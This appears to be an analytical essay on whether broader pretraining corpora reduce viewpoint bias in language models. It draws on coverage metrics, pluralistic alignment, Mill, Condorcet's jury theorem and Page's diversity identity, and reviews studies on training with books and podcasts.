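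Choosing the respects in which a sample should be representative can exclude people. In *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd wrote that they wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also preferred one with few Black and foreign-born residents. When they asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, they left the Black children's answers out of the results. Many readers still took the book as a picture of America. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" can "rarely stand alone".

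### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani turn coverage into a number that researchers can calculate for an answer. Let H be the set of viewpoints that people support on a question, and M the set that the model's answer contains. Then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|,  validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|,

where M ∩ H is the set of viewpoints that appear in both, and the bars mean the number of items in a set. Suppose residents hold five viewpoints on the congestion charge. The model gives four, three of which match the residents' and one of which nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%. If the model adds two more invented viewpoints, its coverage stays at 60% and its validity falls to 50%. Validity therefore penalises a model that seems broad only because it makes things up.

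The same fractions work for a corpus, with M as the set of viewpoints in its texts. Unlike the effective number, coverage weights rare and common viewpoints equally. It also ignores how much text each viewpoint has, so a corpus with one sentence about shopkeepers and a million posts by motorists could have full coverage.

Paraphrases can inflate a count of viewpoints. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, match each viewpoint in an answer to at most one viewpoint on the reference list, so that three versions of the argument about shops aren't counted three times. They also hide common words from the question before comparing viewpoints, because two opposed answers can look alike if both repeat the question. Removing near-duplicates from their reference lists and adding distinct perspectives raised the share of non-redundant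 samples from 48.0% to 90.8%.

One small model's average score for covering the reference viewpoints rose from 16.6 to 46.7 after further training with a reward for coverage, even though its pretraining corpus had not changed. An answer that contains many viewpoints is therefore weak evidence of a broad corpus, as is a fall in political slant, because further training can produce either one without a change to the corpus.

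The accuracy of both fractions depends on the reference list. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a diverse group of raters can't choose a viewpoint they aren't offered. A survey that asks residents only whether they support the charge will miss those who would ban private cars from the centre. A model that mentioned the ban would then lose validity, even though some people hold that view.

### Showing, matching and adopting views

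A broad corpus could serve different purposes in a model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with an invented example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets, in which 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

Overton pluralism means showing all the reasonable views, so a single answer would set out all three. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society accepts at a given time. This purpose depends mainly on coverage, which means the corpus needs enough text about each view for the model to learn it, but the shares can be very uneven. The *Roadmap* warns that a badly defined window can produce false balance, and how much weight each view should get is a separate question.

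Distributional pluralism means giving each view as often as it occurs in a population. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three options, the model would choose those options at the same rates over many separate answers. Ziems and colleagues report that base models already match the opinions in their pretraining data to some extent, as one would expect from next-token prediction. But this only helps if each opinion's share of the corpus is close to its share of the population.

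A close match can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a question with three answers, which people choose 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, yet the model gives no weight to a view that one person in ten holds. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer an option, and the model reverses the two. Its overall figure of 50% is right, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A corpus could make the same kind of error about the congestion charge if it had the right overall share of support but attributed the drivers' views to the bus users.

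Steerable pluralism means that a model can adopt a view on request. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer should follow that priority consistently. To do this, the model needs to know how people who hold a view reason, as well as what they conclude. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed the decision-making processes of particular organisations. In one area, models that scored very differently on following the process produced about equally accurate outputs. A corpus of one-word answers could similarly teach a model which positions people take, but not how to argue for them.

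### Four hard cases

Suppose everything in a corpus about opposition to the congestion charge comes from campaigners who support it and who describe their opponents as too selfish to take the bus. The opponents' own reasons are missing, so the corpus doesn't cover their viewpoint, and the model would probably argue for it badly. Counting positions wouldn't reveal the problem, because both are present. A supporter could still write a summary that opponents would accept, so the test should be whether opponents recognise their reasons in the text, not who wrote it. Second-hand reports can be inaccurate even without hostility. Chasalow and Levy describe how the US Department of Agriculture once relied on selected farmers to estimate their neighbours' harvests. The estimates proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the farmers making them, and in the 1920s the department began asking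 farmers about their own farms.

Millions of people may hold a view but rarely write about it online. Suppose residents divide equally among three viewpoints, but the holders of one write only 1% of the texts and the other two groups each write half of the rest. The effective number of viewpoints is then 3 among the residents but about 2.0 in the corpus. A developer could find this gap only with outside evidence, such as a survey. Repeating the few available texts would correct the shares, but the corpus would still contain only a few writers' reasons for a view that millions hold. Interviews with more of those people would increase the view's share and also add reasons for it.

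Some views survive only in old texts. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of steam-powered vehicles on the road, and probably nobody now thinks that cars need this. If the reference list contains only the views of living people, including the old view adds nothing to coverage, and a model that presented it as a current opinion would lose validity. If the list covers everyone who has ever written about traffic, omitting the old view leaves a gap. A model needs that view to explain the law, but the volume of old writing shouldn't determine how the model describes opinion today. Chasalow and Levy show what can go wrong when past data are used to represent the present. In the 1880s, American life insurers cited the 1870 census and other data when they offered Black customers two thirds of the standard benefit for the same price. Activists replied that mortality rates from the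 era of slavery couldn't represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the rates were.

Finally, suppose fifty people post in favour of the charge and fifty post against it, and then one operator posts a thousand more objections, each from a different automated account. The corpus is now eleven times as large, whether we count documents or accounts. Its effective number of viewpoints has fallen from 2 to about 1.1, because 95% of the posts are now on one side. If we count the people behind the posts instead, there are 50 in favour and 51 against, and the effective number returns to about 2. Removing exact copies would have the same effect if the accounts all posted the same text, but not if a language model had reworded each post. The accounts could also post a thousand different arguments that nobody believes. Variety would then rise sharply, and only a comparison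 with the views of actual people would show that the corpus had become less valid and no broader.

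## The argument that breadth reduces bias, step by step

People who favour broad training data rarely spell out why it should make a model less biased. Their argument seems to need five premises:

1. Models take their biases from their data.
2. Narrow corpora leave views out.
3. Broad corpora bring those views in.
4. Once opposed views are in the corpus, their errors cancel out, or the contrast between them teaches the model to tell them apart.
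5. The gain survives into the finished model.

If all five are true, a model trained on broader text should be less biased than one trained on narrower text. But each could be false even if the other four were true.

### How views get into a model

Pretraining gives good reason to think that models take their biases from their data, because it pushes them towards the frequencies in the corpus.

But a model's output can also exaggerate its data. If 88% of the nurses in a corpus are women, a well-trained model gives "she" a probability of about 88%. Software then uses that probability to choose a word. If it always takes the most probable word, the model will write "she" every time, and the corpus doesn't cause the jump from 88% to 100%. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, the software draws words at random according to the model's probabilities. As the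 temperature approaches 0, it almost always takes the most probable word.

*Gen AI Without Bias?* warns that a model trained on a narrow corpus, "starved of ideological diversity", would only parrot the views in its text and could pass on the unexamined worldview of whoever selected that text. A model trained only on a town-planning journal might know every argument for a congestion charge but few of the reasons drivers give against it. Yet planners also quote their critics and reply to them, so a narrow set of authors can still convey a fairly wide set of views. A model might also work out a missing argument from related ones, such as by adapting objections to road tolls. How much a narrow corpus loses therefore depends on how well second-hand and reconstructed arguments substitute for the originals.

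Adding the motorists' forum would put the drivers' reasons in the corpus, but the model might not learn them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed short biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold, and one smaller model recalled almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which lowers the average penalty most when used for patterns that matter across a lot of text.

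A viewpoint is unlikely to need 40% of a corpus. The threshold falls as models grow, and the largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small today. A model also has to memorise each invented birthplace separately, whereas an argument about traffic shares words and ideas with much other text. Still, a developer could add a rare viewpoint to a corpus and see no change in the model. Gu and colleagues got a model to learn more biographies by removing some at random, so the rest appeared more often. If viewpoints behave similarly, a developer with little room for rare ones might teach a model more of them by including fewer in the corpus.

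### Mill on hearing the other side

The best-known defence of learning from contrast is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people are fallible, so an opinion they suppress may be true. Even a false opinion often contains part of the truth that the accepted one leaves out. People who never hear a true belief challenged tend to hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it.

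In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, Mill exempts mathematics from the need to hear opposing views, because all the argument is on one side. A student can learn the proof of a theorem without meeting anyone who denies it. But in morals and politics, Mill thinks three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals. Someone who doesn't know the rival opinions therefore has no good grounds for preferring their own. He adds that people need to hear the opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest", and not only from their own teachers.

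This is a good reason to include the motorists' own posts as well as a planner's summary of them. But Mill also says that if an important truth has no opponents left, people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could invent. By that standard, a developer could fill some gaps in a corpus with arguments written for the purpose, although Mill thought it absurd to do without real opponents when they were available.

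Mill's argument is hard to apply to language models because it assumes a reader who compares the two sides. Mill credits humanity's progress to people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Next-token prediction has no step for such correction, since it rewards a good imitation of either side. A model trained on both sides has the material Mill thought a good judge needs, but pretraining doesn't require it to reach a judgement.

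### Condorcet's jury theorem

Errors might also cancel out without anyone judging them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how this can happen in a vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result in modern form. The result assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

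If p is 60%, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. If p is 40%, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

If we treat the sources in a corpus as voters, adding sources doesn't always make the majority more reliable. Three sources that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If a developer adds two sources that do no better than a coin toss, this falls to 82.4%, even though the corpus may well be more varied.

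Independence is an even more demanding assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and a language. Suppose the shared evidence is good on 80% of questions, where each source is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each source is right only 30% of the time. Each source is then right 62% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, the majority of a very large number of sources would almost never be wrong. Here the majority would be right on only 80% of questions, because adding sources makes a wrong majority more likely when the evidence is misleading.

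The theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. "Would the congestion charge cut traffic by a tenth?" has such an answer, but philosophers disagree about whether "Should the city charge drivers?" does. The Encyclopedia notes that the answer needn't exist independently of all human beings. A standard that a society had already settled on would be enough, but people who disagree about the charge often disagree about the standard too.

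### Page's identity

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses a similar result about numerical guesses to argue for diverse teams. Let θ be the true value, s₁ to sₙ the guesses, and c their average. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

The squared error of the crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Page (2007) calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem in *Making the Difference*.

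Suppose the true value is 50 and three people guess 40, 60 and 80. Their average is 60, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average about 366.7. The guesses differ from the crowd's average by −20, 0 and 20, so their variance is 800/3, or about 266.7. Subtracting 266.7 from 366.7 gives 100, the crowd's squared error.

The identity holds for any set of numbers. Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that choosing the average is better in expectation than picking one answer at random, and that this holds for many other measures of error.

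The crowd sometimes does much better than that. Page applies the identity to seven experts' predictions of the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. The experts' average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the crowd's squared error was 34.4, less than half that of the best expert. Page also applies the identity to guesses of an ox's weight that the Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the variance was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was only 0.6.

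It is tempting to conclude that more diversity always means less error. But a new guess changes the average individual error as well as the variance, as happens when a fourth person joins the three who guessed 40, 60 and 80:

| Guesses (true value 50) | Average individual error | Variance | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100.0 |
| 40, 60, 80 and 20 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 0.0 |
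| 40, 60, 80 and 110 | 1,175.0 | 668.8 | 506.3 |

The guess of 20 is poor, but it makes the crowd exactly right because it errs in the opposite direction to the others. The guess of 110 adds more diversity and makes the crowd's error five times as large. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page's theorem for a related reason, that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Page has only rearranged the bias-variance decomposition, a standard formula in statistics. The identity is still true, but because it is a rearrangement, it can't be used to choose which sources to add.

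Page accepts that only relevant diversity helps. People trying to make a car use less fuel will probably benefit from a colleague who thinks about the weight of its parts, but not from one who thinks about their colour. For a corpus, the most useful new sources err in the opposite direction from the existing ones. To look for them, a developer needs some idea of which way the existing sources are wrong.

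### Errors that don't cancel

Sources often copy one another or rely on the same newspaper, so their errors are correlated. Suppose n sources have errors with the same variance s², and the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of the sum of their errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

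With s² = 100, the results are as follows.

| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.9 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 30.1 |

If the errors are independent, a thousand sources almost eliminate them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, most of the benefit comes from the first ten sources, and the variance never falls below 30, however many are added. A thousand of these correlated sources do about as well as three or four independent ones.

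The same table contains a good argument for breadth rather than size. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.1 have a lower variance than a thousand with a correlation of 0.3. A developer who already has a thousand posts from one forum would gain very little from a thousand more, but could gain a lot from a few sources that rely on different evidence.

However, even if the correlation were zero, averaging wouldn't remove an error that all the sources share. If every estimate of the charge's effect on traffic is 10 points too high because it relies on the same faulty survey, the average will be too. This adds 100 to the expected squared error, however many sources there are. Organised campaigns can create such errors deliberately.

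*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether next-token prediction itself favours the truth. Small models learned from maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would split the probability evenly between the two. A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% to the correct solution when the wrong ones contained random mistakes, but only 48.8%, roughly what copying would produce, when the wrong ones all followed one false rule. In a related test where solutions based on the false rule outnumbered correct ones four to one, the model favoured the false solution in 90% of pairs.

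Training therefore gave the truth a modest advantage over scattered errors, but usually none over a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov found one exception he couldn't explain, a false rule of a different design that lost some probability to the correct answer. These were small models solving maths problems, so we can infer little from the percentages about large models and politics. But viewpoints are usually closer to consistent rules than to random mistakes. People on either side of the congestion charge, for example, don't each have a random reason for their position.

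### Averaging or learning by context

Condorcet and Page both describe ways of merging many answers into one, which pretraining doesn't do by itself. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered a model that learns perfectly from several sources that all answer the same range of questions. They proved that it reproduces the mixture of the sources' answers, and that this mixture can't outperform the best source. The model acts like a majority vote only at a low temperature.

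Suppose 40 of 100 sources answer a factual question correctly, and the other 60 are spread evenly over thirty wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on them is right 40% of the time. Near 0 it is right every time, because each wrong answer has only two sources behind it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess. A model they trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when the temperature was close to 0. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. The researchers think this was because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer scattered errors to remove.

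*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with statements about an invented world. Each of its 100 simulated experts knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their statements answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy was close to that of the individual experts.

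On contested questions, a low temperature removes the minority view in the same way that it removes scattered factual errors. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 62% and "no" a probability of 38% on the congestion charge, it will always answer "yes" at a temperature near 0. People therefore can't rely on a broad corpus both to correct mistakes and to preserve a range of opinion.

Averaging is also a poor description of what the model has learned. In the earlier example, a base model's answer on the congestion charge depends on whether it has just read text by planners or by motorists, so changing the opening text can affect the answer more than a modest change in the corpus.

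Abreu and colleagues show how learning by context can succeed where voting fails. They point out that non-experts often share their misconceptions, so a majority vote may well be wrong. A model can still outperform all its sources if people mostly write about what they know. For two sources, a and b, it can do so only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

Here r measures how well each source answers a given question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that source, and E is the average over questions. The argument requires that, on the whole, the source that answers a question better also writes more about it. This seems likely for contract law, which lawyers write about more than anyone else. It seems less likely for a health scare, if the people who believe in it write far more about it than doctors do.

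The idea that contrast teaches is most plausible as a claim about learning by context. If the corpus contained only the planning journal, distinguishing planners from motorists wouldn't lower the penalty, so training wouldn't teach the model to do it. Once the forum is in the corpus, the difference matters for every prediction about the charge. The model then learns who tends to hold which view, but it could become very good at this without getting any better at telling which view is right or at treating both fairly.

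### From the base model to the finished one

Broader data may improve a base model, but most people use an assistant that has been through post-training. *Gen AI Without Bias?* argues that post-training is no substitute for a broad foundation of knowledge. This argument has some merit, since a developer can more easily train an assistant to explain the drivers' case if the base model has already learned it.

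But post-training can also stop an assistant from expressing a view found in the base model, or widen the range of views in its answers without changing the corpus, as it did for Fu and colleagues' small model. An assistant trained on a broad corpus could therefore present fewer sides than one trained on a narrower corpus. Isolating the effect of the corpus requires experiments that change it and keep post-training the same.

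### A neutral model, or more views to draw on

The five premises could support the strong conclusion that broad data make a model neutral, or the weaker conclusion that broad data make more views available to it.

The strong conclusion holds only if errors cancel, which requires that a correct answer exists and that the sources' errors are fairly independent. This may sometimes happen on a factual question, such as how the charge affects traffic. But whether the city should introduce the charge has no agreed correct answer for errors to cancel around. The model's probability of answering "yes" depends on how much each side wrote and how much of it the developer kept, and neither Page's identity nor the jury theorem implies that this probability is neutral. Learning by context doesn't help either, because a model that gives planners' answers to planners and motorists' answers to motorists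 isn't neutral towards either group.

The weak conclusion requires much weaker assumptions. The corpus has to include enough of the missing views for the model to learn them, and post-training mustn't make them inaccessible. Errors don't have to cancel, and the views don't need equal shares of the text. A user who asks for the best case against the charge could then get the reasons drivers actually give, and a developer who wants balanced answers would have better material to work with.

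Having more views available doesn't necessarily make a model less biased, though. The motorists' forum may contain insults about cyclists as well as arguments about shops, and the model can learn both. Adding the forum could therefore improve the model's coverage of the dispute while also strengthening a stereotype of cyclists.

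## Why long-form writing and conversation are singled out

A post that reads "No more driving tax!" shows which side its author takes on a congestion charge but gives no reason, so it hardly contains a viewpoint. In a 2,000-word essay, the same driver could explain that she works nights and has no bus home, admit that the charge would clear the roads at noon, and answer the people who tell her to cycle. The main attraction of long-form text, such as books, essays, long interviews and threaded discussions, is that it has room for people's reasons, qualifications and replies in their own words.

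### A long text with one side

Suppose a lobbyist for motorists publishes a 90,000-word book against the charge. It may well contain thirty arguments, far more than any post, but they all support the same position. A model trained on it would get better at arguing against the charge but not for it. The book has room for qualifications, but the lobbyist can leave out the inconvenient ones or use the space to repeat the main point.

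A book includes replies only if its author writes them, and the lobbyist may invent weak opponents. An interview or a forum thread involves other people, which should help, but only if they object. Andrew J. Salvati, writing on a sound-studies blog about the comedian Theo Von's long interview with Donald Trump, complains that Von was too credulous. Listeners did not learn from the interview that builders had completed only 452 miles of border wall by the end of Trump's first term, much of it replacing existing barriers. Salvati thinks a candidate who gives so much time to non-journalists is unlikely to meet much resistance. Even debate programmes may contain less disagreement than they used to, if the title of *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) is a fair summary.

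Replies can also be abusive. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025) found podcasts on both the left and the right that had at least one toxic exchange in almost every episode. Five shows produced 63.6% of the toxic exchanges on the channels it classed as right-leaning, so choosing different shows could change a podcast corpus a good deal even if the conversations stayed just as long.

The lobbyist's book is the best source for hearing a view in its holder's own words. Mill wanted people to hear opinions from those who believe them, and the lobbyist presumably believes what the book says. The Federalist's *Men listen to podcasters like Andrew Schulz* (2025) makes a similar case for long interviews, in which guests have time to relax and stop concentrating on soundbites. Its author produces a long-form podcast and admits to being biased. The argument is plausible, but a relaxed guest may talk about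 something other than their opinions. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (Much, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) describes how Schulz's own interview with Trump, shortly before the 2024 election, opened with fatherhood, family and celebrity.

A model may not process a long text whole during training, either. It reads a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, used windows of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, which is about twenty minutes of speech. If a guest makes a claim in the tenth minute and the host rebuts it in the ninetieth, no window of that size contains both, so the model learns to predict the rebuttal without the claim in its context. Developers can extend the window, and *Stacked from One* (2026) tests one way of doing so on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Without a longer window,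 a corpus of long texts does little to help a model learn connections between such distant passages.

### Counting words or counting people

*WavePulse* (2024) describes a talk-radio collection with 2.8 billion words from 284,000 hours, or about 164 words a minute. At 150 words a minute, a two-hour interview has 18,000 words, as many as 600 posts of 30 words each. The interview has two speakers, while the posts could come from 600 people.

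Suppose 600 residents each write one such post, 360 in favour of the congestion charge and 240 against, and one opponent gives a two-hour interview. For simplicity, we can treat all 18,000 words as the opponent's. If text i has nᵢ words and a weight of nᵢ^α, the share of the corpus in favour is

S = Σ nᵢ^α (texts in favour) / Σ nᵢ^α (all texts).

With α = 0, every text counts equally. With α = 1, every word does.

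| Weighting | Interview's weight, in posts | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Every text counts equally (α = 0) | 1 | 60% |
| Square root of length (α = 0.5) | 24.5 | 58% |
| Every word counts equally (α = 1) | 600 | 30% |

Ordinary pretraining is closest to the last row, because it penalises the model on every token. One talkative opponent has turned a clear majority into a clear minority. Books make the problem worse because they are so long. *Institutional Books* (2026), a release of digitised volumes from Harvard Library, has 217 billion tokens in 983,000 volumes, or about 221,000 tokens each. At four tokens for every three words, one volume has as many tokens as about 5,500 of the residents' posts.

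But the 30% figure probably exaggerates the effect on a model's yes-or-no answer. The guest might state a position on the charge ten times in two hours, while the 600 posts state one 600 times. The guest's extra words mostly give the model more practice at the guest's arguments, examples and manner of speaking. So token weighting may distort a model's reasons more than its position, though this depends on how often the guest repeats the conclusion.

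If every text counted equally, a careful book would matter no more than a slogan. A developer could instead limit how much text any one speaker contributes, which would keep the long arguments but stop a few people from dominating. This requires knowing who is speaking, which transcripts don't always record.

Developers usually choose weights for other reasons. The Common Pile includes transcripts of more than 1.1 million YouTube videos, totaling over 470,000 hours, from just over 2,000 channels. At 150 words a minute, an average channel supplies about 2 million words. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources and gave more weight to those whose models performed well, rather than weighting sources by size alone. They assumed that the smallest sources were of high quality and repeated them about six times during a trillion tokens of training. This procedure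 can reduce the weight of a large but unhelpful source, such as patents, but it doesn't account for how many people or viewpoints a source contains.

### Who speaks on podcasts

Much and colleagues analysed 36,659 episodes of leading American podcasts from 2024 and two sets of survey data. They found that audiences for non-political shows divide more by preference for masculine or feminine content than by ideology, and that men and women therefore hear different political messages. Both presidential candidates appeared on such shows, but Trump's appearances were more frequent and substantially longer than Kamala Harris's. A corpus that weighted these interviews by length would therefore contain more of Trump's words than Harris's because of campaign strategy rather than how many voters agreed with him.

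The study also suggests that a developer couldn't balance a podcast corpus just by taking equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing political shows. Much of the relevant material is on comedy or sport programmes, which a list of political shows would leave out. Much and colleagues think podcasts explain only a small part of the widening gap between young men's and young women's votes. But their effect on voters is weak evidence of their effect on a model, which would be trained on every transcript it was given.

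The choice of platform also matters. In *Podcast Outcasts*, Balci, Patel and colleagues (2024) compared 6,272 podcast videos from Rumble, a video site popular with the American right, with the same number from YouTube. They transcribed the videos, identified the twenty most common topics on each platform, and checked which were also among the top twenty in samples of political channels.

| Platform | Shared with left-wing sample | Shared with centrist sample | Shared with right-wing sample |
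|---|---|---|---|
| Rumble | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| YouTube | 20% | 30% | 25% |

YouTube's list included American football, rap and sports cars, while Rumble's was mostly politics. These percentages measure overlap in topics, so they don't show whether speakers agreed. Abortion, for example, was a leading topic in all three political samples, whose speakers presumably disagreed about it. The researchers found more direct evidence of a right-wing lean in the words Rumble's podcasters used about abortion and the attack on the US Capitol, which matched common right-wing narratives. The Rumble material is also concentrated, with *The Dan Bongino Show* alone supplying 576 of the videos, or 9%.

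Both studies describe text that a developer could use for training, but neither tests a model trained on it, so we can't tell from them whether podcasts would make a model more or less biased. They do show that a corpus of long conversations could be enormous and still overrepresent a few hosts and their favourite guests.

### Experiments that measured ability

Developers already train language models on long-form text and conversation. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), books made up 16% of GPT-3's training data, and forums, social media and other conversations made up half of the data for Google's PaLM. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) identifies several models that certainly trained on Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books. Developers are still interested in books,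 and Microsoft and OpenAI both helped fund *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), an earlier, 242-billion-token release of the Harvard collection.

Most experiments with such collections have measured models' abilities. *Stacked from One* found that models trained without Books3 predicted text less well than models trained with it. The paper suggests that expert authors write well-structured, logical prose, but it didn't test whether the books changed a model's views. Kandpal and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and programming.

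In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model almost entirely on old books. The Harvard collection supplied 97.68% of its 54 billion tokens, and court proceedings supplied 0.07%. British parliamentary debates supplied only 0.36%, although they are some of the best long-form text for hearing both sides, because opponents answer each other in their own words. The researchers tested the model's general ability and whether it knew about events after 1913, but they did not test it for bias.

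A corpus of this kind can reflect a narrow outlook despite its size. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes Talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Its answers describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways and express doubt that there will be a second world war. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that the written record is itself a biased sample of how people in the past behaved. Most people never wrote a book, so adding more books can't fully make up for their absence.

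### Experiments that came closer to bias

Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, a collection with 22 sources, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on what remained. Without books, which were 7% of the data, the model did 2.7% worse on average at answering questions. The average toxicity score of its text also fell by 6.2%. The books contained more profanity and sexual content than any other type of source, which makes this drop less surprising.

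One of the tests behind that average used prompts about gender, race and religion. The toxicity score for these prompts fell from 4.6 to 4.0 when books were removed from the training data, but the margins of error, 0.7 and 0.8, were larger than the difference. The test measures toxic language, so it could miss a politely worded stereotype. Removing the Pile's social sources changed the score only from 4.6 to 4.7, but they made up 1.2% of the data. These results are weak evidence about bias in either direction, though they don't support the idea that books reduce it.

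de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, provide a more direct test. They trained a Norwegian model with 7 billion parameters on a base corpus that excluded most books and newspapers still under copyright. They then gave copies of this model 10,000 further training steps, each with a different kind of added text. Among other things, they measured "fairness and truthfulness", a single score that combines a test of bias towards groups with a test of whether the model repeats common misconceptions. Higher is better. Dividing the number of words in each addition by the number of documents gives its average length.

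| Added text | Average words per document | Fairness and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.5 |
| Newspapers | 190 | 48.0 |
| Books first written in Norwegian | 34,000 | 55.4 |
| Nonfiction books | 34,400 | 56.5 |
| Fiction books | 45,100 | 48.0 |
| Translated books | 48,800 | 48.2 |

Genre seems to matter more than length. Fiction had the longest books, but it scored 8.5 points below nonfiction and no better than newspaper articles less than a two-hundredth as long. The reason is unclear because the score combines truthfulness and fairness. Novels are full of statements that aren't true, so fiction might have lowered truthfulness without affecting fairness at all. The models also processed only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few to follow an argument through a whole chapter.

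The same researchers trained another model from the start on a corpus that included all the books and newspapers and more web text. It scored 51.0, against 53.5 for the base model after the same number of steps. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the scores were 46.1 and 50.6. The larger corpus improved most of the other skills they tested, so adding data can make a model more capable without making it fairer.

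Models can absorb prejudice from book-length writing too. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on 593 bestselling novels, making a separate version for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They asked each version to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". For Llama 3 70B, the share of completions with a woman rose from 8% in the 1950s version to 22% in the 2010s version. But on other prompts, the share that blamed a Muslim for defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48%, and the share with a Black mathematician fell from 28% to 6%.

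Each figure comes from only 50 completions, so 8% is four answers and 22% is eleven. The general pattern is more convincing because three different models developed similar associations after training on the same novels. All the versions learned from long texts, in segments of about 8,000 tokens, and their biases still differed by decade. White, male and Christian authors wrote most of the books. The study didn't test short texts, so it can't show whether headlines from the same decades would have been worse.

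### Separating length from everything else

None of these studies separates the effect of length from the effects of source and topic. Books differ from newspapers in their authors, subjects and editing as well as their length. Researchers have studied stereotype scores by removing a forum such as Reddit from the training data, but this removes particular people and subjects along with the format.

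A better experiment would ask the same people to write in both forms. Suppose 2,000 people, chosen to include many positions on the congestion charge and other disputes, each write one 1,500-word essay and fifty 30-word posts on the same question. Both collections would have 3 million words, with the same writers, topics and positions. Researchers could add each collection to the same background corpus and train otherwise identical models, with a context window long enough for a whole essay.

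A third version would cut the essays into 30-word pieces and scatter them through the corpus. If the whole essays did better than the pieces, the benefit would come from seeing connected arguments. If the pieces did as well as the whole essays and both did better than the posts, the benefit would come from what people write when they have more space. To test one-sidedness too, the researchers could repeat all three versions using only authors who oppose the charge, with enough of them to keep the word count the same.

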